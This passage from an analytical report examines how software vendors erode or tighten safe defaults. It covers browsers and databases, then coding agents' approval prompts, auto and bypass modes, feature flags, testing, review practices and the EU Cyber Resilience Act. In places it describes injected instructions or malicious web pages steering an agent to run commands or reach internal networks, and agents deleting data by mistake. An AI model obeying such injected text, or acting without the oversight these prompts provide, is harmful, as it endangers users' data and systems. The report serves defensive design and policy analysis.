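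Google tested the new default on a small share of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. In October 2025, Google announced the change a year ahead and contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. It planned to start in April 2026 with the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stronger protection against dangerous sites.

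The change shipped with the desktop release of Chrome 154 on 22 September, slightly earlier than planned, according to *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026), an article on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed on 21 October that the prompt was on by default for all users. Pogorelec's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) quotes early figures from Google showing that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and under 1 percent see three or more. Users can turn the prompt off.

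This is a rare case of a vendor adding a prompt for everyone. It was practical because the prompt appears far less often than those in Windows Vista and in coding agents. Google spent about ten years getting other people to remove the causes of the prompt before switching it on.

It can move faster when fewer organisations have to act. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives a little over three months' notice of another full-page warning. From 15 March 2027, Chrome is due to stop trusting organisations that sign certificates if they use a common type of key called P-256. Google had already contacted all the affected organisations, but website owners who depend on them still have to install new certificates by then.

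### A rollback with an end

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, often to keep a user logged in. The browser sends it back with each request to that site. For years browsers sent it even when a different site had triggered the request, so a malicious page could make a visitor's browser send a payment order to a bank with the cookie that proved the visitor had logged in.

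Google reversed that default in Chrome 80. Chrome would keep a cookie out of most requests triggered by other sites unless the developer had labelled it `SameSite=None` and sent it over HTTPS. This threatened to break login systems and payment pages whose developers hadn't added the label, so Google included a temporary exception that let unlabelled cookies through for two minutes in some login processes.

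Chromium's *SameSite Updates*, a public log from the open-source project behind Chrome, records the rollout. Half the users of Chrome's most experimental versions received the new behaviour in October 2019. Google began enforcing it for a small group of ordinary users in the week of 17 February 2020 and expanded the group twice in March. On 3 April, Google switched enforcement off for ordinary users because of the pandemic. PortSwigger's *Browser developer intends to renew its privacy efforts over the summer* reports that Google wanted to avoid disrupting sites such as banks, online grocers and government services.

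The rollback lasted a little over three months. Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) announced it as temporary on the day it began, and the log listed summer as the target for restarting. Google's stated reason was unrelated to the merits of the new default. Google left the new behaviour on for half the users of test versions so developers could still find and fix broken sites. Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020), published on 28 May, set a restart date of 14 July. Google restarted the rollout that day and raised the target to all users on 11 August.

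In March 2021 Google removed the switches on Chrome's experimental settings page that let individual users turn the new default off. Companies could still keep the old behaviour through an administrator's policy, but Google had said from the start that this policy was temporary.

It's impossible to say which of these steps mattered most, but a rollback with no date and no continuing tests would have been easier to forget. Microsoft's pause of the macro block in Office was also short, but it began without notice and drew much more criticism.

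The log is also a useful precedent for feature flags. In July the stricter default reached even people still on Chrome 80, 81 and 83, and outsiders could see the date and rough size of each stage in the log.

### The cookie default that Google never changed

Third-party cookies belong to a site other than the one the user is visiting, and advertising companies use them to follow people around the web. The SameSite change left them working as long as developers labelled them. In January 2020 Google promised to go much further and remove them from Chrome altogether, with a set of replacement technologies called the Privacy Sandbox. The deadline kept moving:

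| Date of announcement | Plan for third-party cookies |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove them within two years |
| June 2021 | Remove them by late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Start removing them in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Start removing them in early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Keep them, and ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | Keep them, and don't show users a separate prompt |

Google got only as far as a trial that blocked third-party cookies for about 1 percent of Chrome users from January 2024. The default didn't change for nearly everyone else, so Google failed to deliver a promised tightening rather than eroding an existing safe default. A survey that covered only changes between releases would miss this failure.

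Advertising companies and publishers had a lot to lose from the removal of third-party cookies, but Google's interests were mixed. It sells advertising that uses the cookies, but it also has a lot of data about people from its search engine and YouTube, so losing them might have hurt its rivals more. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. According to Competition Policy International's *UK Google settle on Privacy Sandbox commitments*, the regulator feared that advertising money would become even more concentrated on Google and that newspapers would lose revenue.

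In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google and began overseeing how Google designed and introduced the replacement for third-party cookies (CMA, 2022). Google could still remove the cookies, but it had to address the CMA's competition concerns first. One reason Google gave for the delay in April 2024 was that the CMA needed time to study test results. IAPP's *Google ends third party cookie phaseout plans* goes further and describes a pause that the CMA ordered.

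The UK's privacy regulator wanted the opposite result. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month* quotes the regulator's deputy commissioner as being "disappointed that Google has changed its plans". The privacy regulator was pressing Google to protect users from tracking, while another public body was making sure that the protection didn't damage competition. Both had good reasons, but the conflict made it easier for the old default to survive.

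Hunton's *Google Announces Next Steps for Privacy Sandbox and Tracking Protections* records that Google referred to "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry when it dropped the separate prompt in April 2025. An advertising executive quoted by Marketing Dive suspected another motive. Google was facing an antitrust case that might have forced it to sell Chrome, and without the browser it would need cookies like everyone else. This can be only part of the explanation, because Google did not revive the plan after a judge declined to order the sale in September 2025. On 17 October the CMA released Google from its commitments, and Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority issued decision releasing commitments on Google’s Privacy Sandbox* notes that Google had by then announced the retirement of various Privacy Sandbox technologies.

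The co-founder of Movement for an Open Web, which had campaigned against the plan, called the decision "a victory for the Open Web" and described Google's privacy claims as bogus, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

Safari and Firefox show that the stricter default was technically possible. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in September 2019, and in June 2022 it began giving each site a separate store of cookies so that trackers couldn't easily connect visits to different sites. Neither Apple nor Mozilla ran a large advertising business that relied on these cookies, and neither had enough of the market to worry a competition regulator in the same way. Even so, Mozilla postponed an earlier plan in 2013. It said the method made too many mistakes,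 but advertisers had also objected loudly.

In early 2020, Google was working on both cookie changes in the same browser. An advertising company could satisfy the SameSite rule by adding a label to its cookies, but a label would not have exempted it from the removal of third-party cookies. Companies were willing to repair their websites for a safer default, but they fought the change that threatened their income.

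### Databases that anyone could open

MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch, which became popular in the early 2010s, are programs for storing and searching data. Their early versions accepted connections from any network address and required no password. This was convenient on a private network behind a firewall, but a developer who installed one on a rented cloud server could expose the whole database to the public internet without noticing.

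Their makers tightened the defaults in stages:

| Database and version | Date | New default |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB 2.6, official Linux packages | April 2014 | Accepts connections only from the same machine |
| Elasticsearch 2.0 | October 2015 | Accepts connections only from the same machine |
| Redis 3.2 | May 2016 | Refuses connections from other machines if the owner has set no password |
| MongoDB 3.6, all copies | Late 2017 | Accepts connections only from the same machine |
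| Elasticsearch 6.8 and 7.1 | May 2019 | Password protection becomes free, but stays off |
| Elasticsearch 8.0 | February 2022 | Sets up a password and encryption automatically |

Anyone could measure the scale of the problem by scanning the internet for open databases. In February 2015, students at Saarland University in Germany reported about 40,000 open MongoDB servers. Around the start of 2017, criminals began deleting data from open servers and leaving ransom notes. By the second week of January they had hit more than 27,000 MongoDB servers, and later that month they attacked several thousand Elasticsearch servers. Another wave of attacks in September 2017 hit about 26,000 MongoDB servers.

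The makers had begun to make their defaults safer before these attacks. MongoDB's Linux packages had been safer for almost three years when the ransom notes appeared. But a stricter default mainly protects new installations, and many people were still running old versions or had kept an old settings file when they upgraded. A vendor that loosens a default and later tightens it again will have the same problem, because the correction may not reach everyone who installed the product in between.

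Some owners had also opened the newer versions so that another machine could connect, without setting a password. In July 2020 an attacker left ransom notes on almost 23,000 MongoDB databases, nearly half of those reachable from the internet. MongoDB still doesn't require a password by default when people run it on their own servers.

Redis dealt with this better by linking the two settings. In November 2015 its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, published a demonstration of how an outsider could use an open Redis server to take over the whole machine. Version 3.2 then added a "protected mode", which lets a new user work without a password on one machine but sends an explanatory error to anyone who connects from elsewhere. The user then has to set a password or explicitly choose to go without one. Agent software could use the same idea, for example by letting a user turn off prompts only while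 a sandbox is running.

Protected mode is not on by default in every copy of Redis, so the safety of a new installation depends on where the user downloaded it. The official image for Docker, a tool that packages software to run in isolated containers, turns the mode off so that containers can connect to each other. In October 2025 the security company Wiz estimated that about 330,000 Redis servers were reachable from the internet and that 60,000 of them had no password. Such counts come from different scanners and can't be compared over time, so they don't show how much the new defaults helped.

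Elasticsearch took the longest to require a password, and money is a likely reason. Elastic, the company behind it, charged extra for password protection until May 2019, two months after Amazon released a version of Elasticsearch with free security features. Elastic then took almost three more years to turn the protection on by default. In the summer of 2020, before it did so, another attacker wiped thousands of open databases, many of them running Elasticsearch.

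### When vendors tightened

Attacks clearly helped bring about safer defaults in databases, but companies can tighten defaults without them. Google tightened the rules for cookies and HTTP pages without a sudden disaster, after waiting until usage data showed that the stricter default would interrupt few people. Database makers did not prepare for as long. They could act because users had to change only a line or two of settings to let another machine connect.

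In each successful case, people who needed the old behaviour could explicitly request it, at least for a time, and the vendor kept its income. The two cases in which revenue was at stake went worst. Google abandoned its plan, and Elastic delayed for years. This is worrying for agent software if vendors come to depend on selling long unattended runs.

Outside researchers could also count open databases in an afternoon and embarrass the company that made the software. An agent's loose settings on someone's laptop don't usually appear in a scan, so vendors may feel less pressure to fix them.

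These cases are a biased sample, however. Google employees wrote or co-wrote all four studies of certificate warnings, and a company is more likely to publish a redesign that worked than one that failed. Vendors announce stricter defaults in blog posts but may give a looser one only a single line in a changelog, as OpenClaw did. The databases became famous because criminals attacked them. PostgreSQL, an older database, has accepted only local connections by default for decades, and hardly anyone has written about that default.

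## Which practices inside a project protect its defaults?

The most useful practices are a test that compares what successive releases allow on an unconfigured installation, and a rule that a second person must approve any difference. Both apply before a release reaches users. Changelogs, release channels and managed settings also help, but mostly after the vendor has decided to loosen a default. The evidence for all these practices is limited and comes mainly from individual cases.

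### Changelogs, labels and version numbers

A complete changelog exposes changes that people wouldn't notice while using the program. Anthropic left the 60-second timer out of its changelog, which shows why a project shouldn't rely on developers remembering to add an entry. One commenter replying to Thariq asked why Anthropic didn't at least have an AI check the release notes against the code changes since the previous release. That check would take little effort and would work even when the developer didn't think of the change as a safety matter.

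A separate label helps readers find changes to protections in a long list. OpenClaw has no such label, but it has often put stricter defaults under "Breaking". For example, in February 2026 it used that heading for a restriction on requests from outside programs, and named the setting that restores the old behaviour. It only sometimes puts looser defaults under the same heading.

| Release | Change to the default | Direction | Heading |
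|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.12 | Outside programs can't choose which session their request joins | Tighter | Breaking |
| 2026.2.23 | The agent's browser can open addresses on private networks | Looser | Breaking |
| 2026.2.24 | The agent's routine check-ins can't go out as direct messages | Tighter | Breaking |
| 2026.2.25 | Check-ins can go out as direct messages again | Looser | Breaking |
| 2026.3.31 | Plugin installs stop if the safety scan fails | Tighter | Breaking |
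| 2026.4.2 | Host commands run without prompts | Looser | Changes |
| 2026.4.10 | The browser has stricter limits on where it can go | Tighter | Fixes |
| 2026.4.20 | No-prompt mode stops rejecting some scripts | Looser | Fixes |

OpenClaw labelled two of these four looser defaults as breaking changes. When it allowed the direct messages again, it also named the setting that keeps them blocked. So by April the maintainers had already used this label for looser defaults, but they didn't use it for the most serious one. They may apply it to changes that existing users would soon notice, since the browser change also renamed a setting and people notice unexpected messages. OpenClaw listed the stricter browser limits under "Fixes", so its labels are inconsistent for both looser and stricter defaults.

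Labeling a loosened default as a breaking change also doesn't make it safe. OpenClaw announced under "Breaking" that it was opening private networks to the agent's browser by default. After that change, a malicious web page might have been able to steer the agent to a home router or an internal company site. GitLab's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), an entry in a database of known vulnerabilities, classifies this as an insecure default of medium severity. The first fixed version, 2026.4.14, came about seven weeks after the release that announced the change.

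OpenClaw has since added two more labels, "Security and trust" and "Limits and compatibility", which appear in its *Release notes* for version 2026.9.1. The security label doesn't show whether a change tightens or loosens protections, although some entries state that permissions stay the same. Under the other label, OpenClaw admits that shorter tooltips left screen reader users without some useful context, and it could record loosened defaults there in the same way. However, the labels recur under each topic, so a reader has to look through the whole document to find every change to a protection.

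Version numbers could give a stronger signal that a default has been loosened. In semantic versioning, a common convention, each release has three numbers, and developers raise the first when a change is incompatible with earlier versions. None of the three products marks looser defaults this way. Anthropic made auto mode the default within the 2.1 series, so only the last number changed. Codex is still below version 1.0, where the convention allows any change at any time, and OpenClaw numbers its releases by date.

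A vendor could raise the first number of the version whenever it loosens the default permissions. If an action used to need approval and now runs unchecked, the next release would be 3.0. Besides informing users, the new number could keep some of them on the old default until they chose to upgrade. Anthropic warns that the update command of npm, a tool for installing software, may hold Claude Code within the range of versions the user first installed. The new number wouldn't help users of Claude Code's own installer, which updates the program in the background.

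### Testing an unconfigured installation

A regression test checks that a new release hasn't broken something that worked before. Developers could automate the before-and-after test of defaults, with its fixed list of actions, as a regression test for every release. A script can send the tool calls in place of the model, so the results don't depend on the model's output. If an action that used to wait or fail now runs, the test fails and the developers can't publish the release until they deal with the change.

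The table shows the test on two versions of Heron, the invented agent.

| Action | Heron 1 | Heron 2 | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs | Pass |
| Download a web page | Runs | Asks the user | Pass |
| Delete a project file | Asks the user | Runs | Fail |
| Push code to a remote repository | Asks the user | Classifier decides | Needs a person's judgment |
| Read a password file outside the project | Blocked | Blocked | Pass |

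Each version runs two of the five actions without any check, so a test that only counted them would pass Heron 2. Comparing the actions one by one shows that deletion no longer triggers a prompt. For the push, one check has replaced another, and the test can't determine whether the classifier is safer than the user. The test should record which check applies rather than the classifier's verdict, because verdicts can change between identical runs.

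Suppose Heron's developers then release version 2.1, which again asks before deletions and pushes, and the test passes. A week later they turn on a feature flag that lets pushes run without a check. Users lose a protection, but the test doesn't run again because there is no new release. Even if it did run, it might miss the change, because a clean machine might not have fetched the flag yet.

To catch this, the developers would have to run the test whenever they change a flag, and every day on an installation that has already fetched its flags. They could also test the flags before using them. Ten flags with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 5,120 checks for five actions. A script could run these, but a realistic list of actions would be much longer, so most projects would probably test each flag separately and accept that they might miss some interactions between flags.

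OpenClaw's release notes describe narrower tests of this kind. In February, OpenClaw added automated tests to keep a fixed bug in attachment handling from returning. Many of the security fixes in the next release also came with tests. These tests protect against accidental changes, but not against maintainers deliberately loosening a default.

Even the broader test can't stop a deliberate change, because developers can update the expected results along with the default. When OpenClaw turned off prompts for host commands, it also changed its diagnostic command's reports to match. But the test still makes developers edit a file that lists what the agent may do without asking, so a reviewer can clearly see the change and object to it.

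### Approval before a change

Services such as GitHub can require approval from particular people before anyone changes certain files. An agent project could apply this rule to the files that set its defaults and to the expected results of its test. An approver would then catch a developer who loosens a default without seeing the consequences. Several people who replied to Thariq thought Anthropic needed a second approver, although Thariq's answers don't make clear whether someone else had reviewed the timer.

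A rule that covered only obvious permission settings could easily have missed the timer, because Thariq didn't think of the question tool as a safeguard. Checking the expected results would be a better way to catch it, if the list of actions included a question that nobody answers.

Public discussion brings in people who depend on a default in ways the developers don't know about. In OpenClaw's April notes, most entries under "Changes" have a pull request number that readers can use to find the discussion. The entry for turning off the prompts has none, which makes the reasons for that change harder to find, though it may still have been reviewed.

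To ship a change that affects websites, a Chromium developer must send an "intent to ship" to a public mailing list and get approval from at least three of the project's API owners. According to Chromium's *Blink API owners*, the owners give reasons when a decision might otherwise be unclear. ChromeStatus' *Launching streamlined intent process* lists separate reviews for privacy, security, business users, debugging and testing.

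The process also restricts experiments. Chromium's *Launching Features* lets developers try a change on test versions without the API owners' approval, but requires that approval for an experiment on 1 percent of ordinary users. Larger experiments are exceptional and need three approvals. To run an experiment for more than six numbered releases, developers have to show progress and request an extension. Anthropic, by contrast, announced one of its gradual rollouts in July only after it had reached everyone.

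Before removing a feature, Chromium's developers have to explain why, estimate how many people the removal would inconvenience and suggest an alternative. They normally have to mark the feature as deprecated for at least one release first. OpenAI gave users much less help when it retired Codex's strict approval option.

An agent vendor couldn't copy Chromium's review rules exactly, because they exempt changes that don't affect web developers, and a similar exemption would cover changes to most approval prompts. The vendor would need to require a proposal for any change in what an unconfigured installation allows. Chromium's process is also designed mainly to keep websites working, so it is better evidence that a large project can sustain public review than that such review keeps defaults safe.

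### Release channels and the August rollout

Release channels let some users receive changes later than others, so the vendor can find faults before they reach everyone. Claude Code has a "latest" channel and a "stable" one, which is usually about a week behind and skips releases with major faults. The timer lasted about two days, so people on the stable channel probably never received it. One commenter suggested adding a beta channel, as Chrome has, and thought the timer should have started there.

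But Anthropic's own installer defaults to the "latest" channel, so people who configure nothing are among the first to receive a loosened default. People who install the standard package from Homebrew, a popular installer for macOS, get the stable channel instead. Neither channel can delay a change that Anthropic makes through a feature flag.

Anthropic handled its August 2026 switch to auto mode much better than its release of the timer. It announced the change a week ahead and promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default. It also shows users a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode. In VS Code, the notice is a card that stays until the user dismisses it, but in the terminal it appears only once, at the top of a session, where it is easy to miss. In an emergency, Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, which would restore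 the prompts in new sessions.

Anthropic respects an explicit choice of another mode by asking those users only once whether they want to switch. Declining leaves their setting unchanged, and accepting gives more protection to anyone who normally uses bypass mode. But users who liked the prompts had no reason to set Manual explicitly before August, because it was already the default, so Anthropic notified them instead of asking. It could have asked everyone once, which would have interrupted more people but let those who relied on the prompts keep them.

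Anthropic gave the new mode to subscribers first, so its first users were individuals without an administrator. That order also made it hard to tell whether the mode affected accidents, because subscribers and Enterprise customers do different kinds of work and might have different accident rates anyway. If Anthropic had first switched a small random share of users on every plan, it could have compared them with similar users who still had the prompts.

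### Settings that fail towards the stricter choice

Claude Code doesn't let a repository's settings files start a session in auto or bypass mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, if those files specify bypass mode, the session starts in Manual. If they specify auto mode, the session starts in the program's built-in default, even when the user's personal settings specify another mode.

That fallback was strict while the built-in default was Manual. Now that the default is usually auto, the fallback can put a developer in auto when they open a repository that requests it, even if they have chosen Manual in their personal settings. The rule should prevent this, but the documentation, if accurate, allows it. Choosing Manual on the command line avoids the problem. A test of the defaults that included such a repository could have caught it.

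The rule also doesn't cover `acceptEdits`, a milder mode that a repository can select. In that mode, Claude doesn't ask before editing files in the working directory or running several commands there, including ones that move or delete files.

Managed settings in Claude Code let an organisation keep its own defaults when the vendor changes the built-in ones. An administrator can fix the starting mode, forbid auto or bypass mode, and require a range of versions, outside which Claude Code won't start. OpenAI doesn't let its own employees turn off Codex's sandbox, and it records how often the network sandbox blocks an action or prompts the user (OpenAI, 2026). A sudden drop in those numbers after an update could alert an administrator that a protection had stopped working.

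These controls are only as strict as the administrator makes them. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Before version 2.1.251, a Claude Code session already running in auto mode also stayed in that mode after an administrator had forbidden it. Individual users usually have no administrator to protect them from a new default.

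A program also needs a safe response when an answer doesn't arrive. Claude Code now has a timer that treats silence as a refusal, the opposite of the one Anthropic withdrew in July. If the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, the program shows a prompt in the terminal, even in auto and bypass modes. The user has two minutes to answer, and pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and tells Claude what to do instead. This keeps a long job going, which was the purpose of the original timer. Claude Code likewise refuses to run an action when the server returns no verdict.

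When a vendor retires an option, showing an error, as Codex does for its retired approval policy, is safer than silently falling back to a default. OpenClaw's April release silently replaces any approval setting it doesn't recognise with the default, which that release also changed to running commands without prompts. A spelling mistake in a strict setting could therefore turn the prompts off, unless OpenClaw's main configuration still required them.

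OpenClaw handled a similar problem better in version 2026.9.1. If its updater can't finish converting the user's approval settings to a new format, it stops the update and displays instructions for fixing the problem.

### What these practices cost

Extra review can delay an urgent security fix. A project can reduce the delay by requiring advance approval only for changes that loosen a default, and reviewing stricter changes after release. Stricter changes can still be mistakes. OpenClaw apparently decided that its block on direct messages was one, and reversed it in the next release. Release channels can cause similar delays, because a stable channel that protects users from a bad default for a week may also make them wait a week for a fix.

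Another objection is that people don't read notices. Version 2026.9.1 of OpenClaw contained 1,186 pull requests from 281 contributors, far more than an ordinary user could review before updating. Even a heading reserved for important changes can become crowded, as in March, when OpenClaw listed six entries under "Breaking", including a removed duplicate command and a change that matters mainly to plugin developers. A better notice would compare the user's settings before and after the update and show only the actions that the agent can now take with less protection.

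Locked settings can also push people towards bypass mode or a different program. This risk is serious because bypass mode is already common, but it arises mainly when administrators forbid the looser modes without offering a sandbox or another way to work with fewer interruptions. Most of the practices here restrict the developers who publish the software and leave users free to change their own settings.

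Vendors can leave an override available but make it hard to use by accident. OpenClaw puts the word "dangerously" in the names of several such settings. From version 2.1.311, Claude Code lets people in bypass mode turn off even the prompt that protects their home folder, but they have to set a variable before starting the program. Claude Code ignores this variable in settings files, so a repository's settings can't turn the prompt off. The override has no effect if the program can't read the organisation's managed settings.

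## Which outside bodies can hold vendors to safe defaults?

The European Union will have the strongest powers from December 2027, when its Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings in most software sold there. The Act can apply to a later update that weakens those defaults, though it isn't clear how it will apply to agents. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies that overrode users' settings, but usually long after the change. Guidance, vulnerability records, buyers and insurers add some pressure, but this mostly doesn't involve rechecking defaults after the first release.

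### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that it also applies to companies based outside the EU. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the Act covers software a user installs but generally not a web application used only through a browser. Claude Code and Codex's command-line program are therefore probably covered, but an agent that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud might not be. The vendor's remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the Act probably also covers the classifier behind auto mode.

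One of the Act's essential requirements is that vendors supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A vendor and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. The Act doesn't define "secure by default" or mention approval prompts. The vendor has to assess the product's risks and decide how to meet the requirement, so a sandbox could be as effective as a prompt, or more so.

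The risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use, including likely human behaviour. Most paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands, so a vendor could hardly assume that its users will read every prompt.

The reset would help someone who has collected allow rules for months and forgotten most of them. But after several updates, "original state" could mean the settings of either the version the user first installed or the current one, and the reset would undo erosion only if it restored the settings of the first installed version.

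Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can fine a vendor up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also demand the vendor's documents, and consumer groups can sue on behalf of users. Vendors of coding agents will mostly check their own compliance, because the Act reserves its stricter assessment procedures for listed categories, such as firewalls and browsers, that don't include coding agents.

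### When an update counts as a new product

Defaults erode in later versions, which the Act covers through the concept of a substantial modification. This is a change that affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The law treats the modified product as new, so the vendor must show that the changed parts comply. According to the Act's introductory text, an update is also substantial if it increases cybersecurity risk.

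The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) comes close to describing the erosion of safe defaults. It suggests that vendors consider whether an update makes known attacks more likely, for example by "weakening existing safeguards". The final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, kept a test based on new threats and changes in risk, according to Lewis Silkin's summary.

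The size of a change doesn't determine whether it counts as substantial. The draft guidance gives the example of a "remember me" option that keeps users logged in, a minor convenience that counts as a substantial change if the vendor hadn't assessed the risk of someone stealing the stored login. The technology company Star reports that the final guidance keeps this example.

Suppose the company that makes Heron, the invented agent, starts selling a version with approval prompts in January 2028 and updates it in June. The answers below are inferences from the Act and the Commission's draft examples.

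| Heron's June update | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off the prompts and puts nothing in their place | Probably | Injected instructions can run commands that users would have seen first |
| Replaces the prompts with a classifier | Unclear | It depends on whether the overall risk rises, and for which users |
| Turns off the prompts inside a sandbox, as the original risk assessment planned | Probably not | The company had already assessed the change and its safeguards |
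| Adds a prompt before deletions | No | The change only reduces risk |

The third answer follows the Commission's example of a factory monitoring system sold with its automatic controls switched off. The manufacturer has already assessed the risks of switching them on and designed safeguards, so switching them on later is not a substantial modification. An agent vendor could likewise describe unattended operation in its first risk assessment and turn the prompts off a year later. This could become a large loophole if authorities accept vague plans, although the vendor would still have to show that the new default is secure.

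The Act could also correct an imbalance in changelogs. OpenClaw has often listed stricter defaults as breaking changes, but it announced its most serious loosening as an ordinary change. Under the Act, a looser default is more likely than a stricter one to create extra work for the vendor.

The Act's treatment of feature flags is unsettled. Its definition refers to any change to the product, which could include one made from the vendor's servers, but the Commission's examples involve updates. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, adds that variants with different configurations or enabled functions count as distinct products. If Heron's flags gave prompts to only half its users, the company might have to assess two products.

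It is also unclear how far the Act, a cybersecurity law, covers an agent's own mistakes. It clearly covers attacks that exploit missing prompts. It defines risk broadly, as potential loss or disruption from an incident, so it might also cover an agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

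A vendor that knows its product no longer meets the requirements must correct the problem, even if it can show that an update was not substantial. This duty applies throughout the support period, which normally lasts at least five years.

Users who want to keep an old default have less protection. The Act requires vendors to separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible, which would let a user accept the fixes and refuse the looser default. But after a substantial modification, a vendor may stop fixing the old version if users can upgrade free of charge and without additional costs. The final guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, gives mandatory new hardware as an example of such a cost, so losing a prompt probably wouldn't qualify. Someone who kept Heron's January version for its prompts could therefore stop getting security fixes.

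### Earlier releases and the duties already in force

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market are exempt from these duties unless the vendor substantially modifies them on or after that date. Even then, the final guidance requires only the modified part to comply, according to the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition.

The defaults that changed in 2026 may therefore stay outside the Act until their vendors change them again. A company that wants a looser default also has a reason to introduce it before December 2027, because later updates will then be judged against the looser setting. The draft guidance partly counters this by saying that vendors of older products should be able to show that their updates were not substantial. A vendor whose program changes every few days would have many updates to account for.

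Reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover older products too. A vendor must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. It must also send more detail within 72 hours, submit a final report later, and inform affected users.

Vendors do not have to report a looser default in itself. If attackers used Heron's missing prompts to steal files, its vendor would probably have to report the theft. The vendor might also have to report a severe incident if Heron wiped a customer's data by mistake. The first warning must state whether the vendor suspects a malicious act, which suggests that incidents with other causes can count too.

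Recent amendments to EU law do not change the requirement for secure defaults. Digital Policy Alert records a provision, in force since 2 August 2026, that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes a proposal for a single place to report incidents under several EU laws.

Technical standards may matter more for defaults than the Commission's general examples, because a standard could spell out secure defaults for agents. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first such standard on 18 November. A vendor that follows a standard can be presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026)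 noted that none had been cited yet.

A separate EU directive on product liability applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. People can claim for destroyed data, but not for data used for professional purposes, so a company whose coding agent deletes its production database would have to rely on other law.

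### Open-source agents

The Act applies to open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. This includes charging for the software or using free software as a platform to earn money from other services. Codex's source code is open, but OpenAI sells access to the models behind it, so the Act probably covers Codex. According to Orrick, donations and separately sold support don't normally make a project commercial.

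An unpaid individual who publishes free agent software falls outside the Act. An organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use may count as a "steward", which has lighter duties. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but the authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act.

A non-commercial project might break no rule if it removed its approval prompts in 2028, as OpenClaw did for host commands in April 2026. The Act would still apply to a company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold. As the product's manufacturer, the company would have to check the components it used and supply the whole product with secure defaults, but this would not benefit people who downloaded OpenClaw directly.

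Exempting volunteers is reasonable, since many would stop publishing if they faced large fines. But the exemption depends on how a project earns money, and an agent can do as much damage whether or not its makers profit from it.

### What the Facebook case established

In December 2009 Facebook changed its website so that some information users had restricted, such as their list of friends, became public. The FTC alleged that Facebook neither warned users properly nor got their approval. The agency can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it argued that the change was both. It called the change unfair partly because Facebook had applied new rules to information that people had shared under the old ones.

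Facebook agreed to a settlement with the FTC in November 2011, and the FTC made it final in August 2012. Facebook had to obtain users' "affirmative express consent" before sharing their information more widely than their privacy settings allowed. It also had to have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

The Facebook settlement is the nearest legal precedent for an agent default that a vendor loosens after people have adopted the product. Users had decided what to entrust to Facebook under one set of protections, which the company then changed. The settlement required Facebook to ask users before overriding restrictions that were already in place. It didn't prohibit loose settings or dictate the design of a feature's first version.

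If an update to Heron silently ignored a developer's instruction to ask before every command, the developer would be in much the same position as the Facebook users. A developer who had only kept a strict default would have a weaker argument. Anthropic's switch to auto mode in August 2026 differs from Facebook's change because the company announced it in advance and didn't switch users who had explicitly chosen another mode.

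The FTC would also have to show that a change was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. Clear notice and an easy way to restore the old default make the injury more avoidable. A vendor that replaced prompts with a good classifier could point to the benefits. The FTC could most easily challenge a vendor that silently removed a protection without replacing it, particularly if the vendor still advertised that protection.

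The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can seek penalties when a company breaks an earlier order. In July 2019 it accused Facebook of doing so, largely by misleading users about how far their settings controlled what outside apps could see. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting the allegations, and a federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The new order requires Facebook, but no other company, to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it and to document its decisions.

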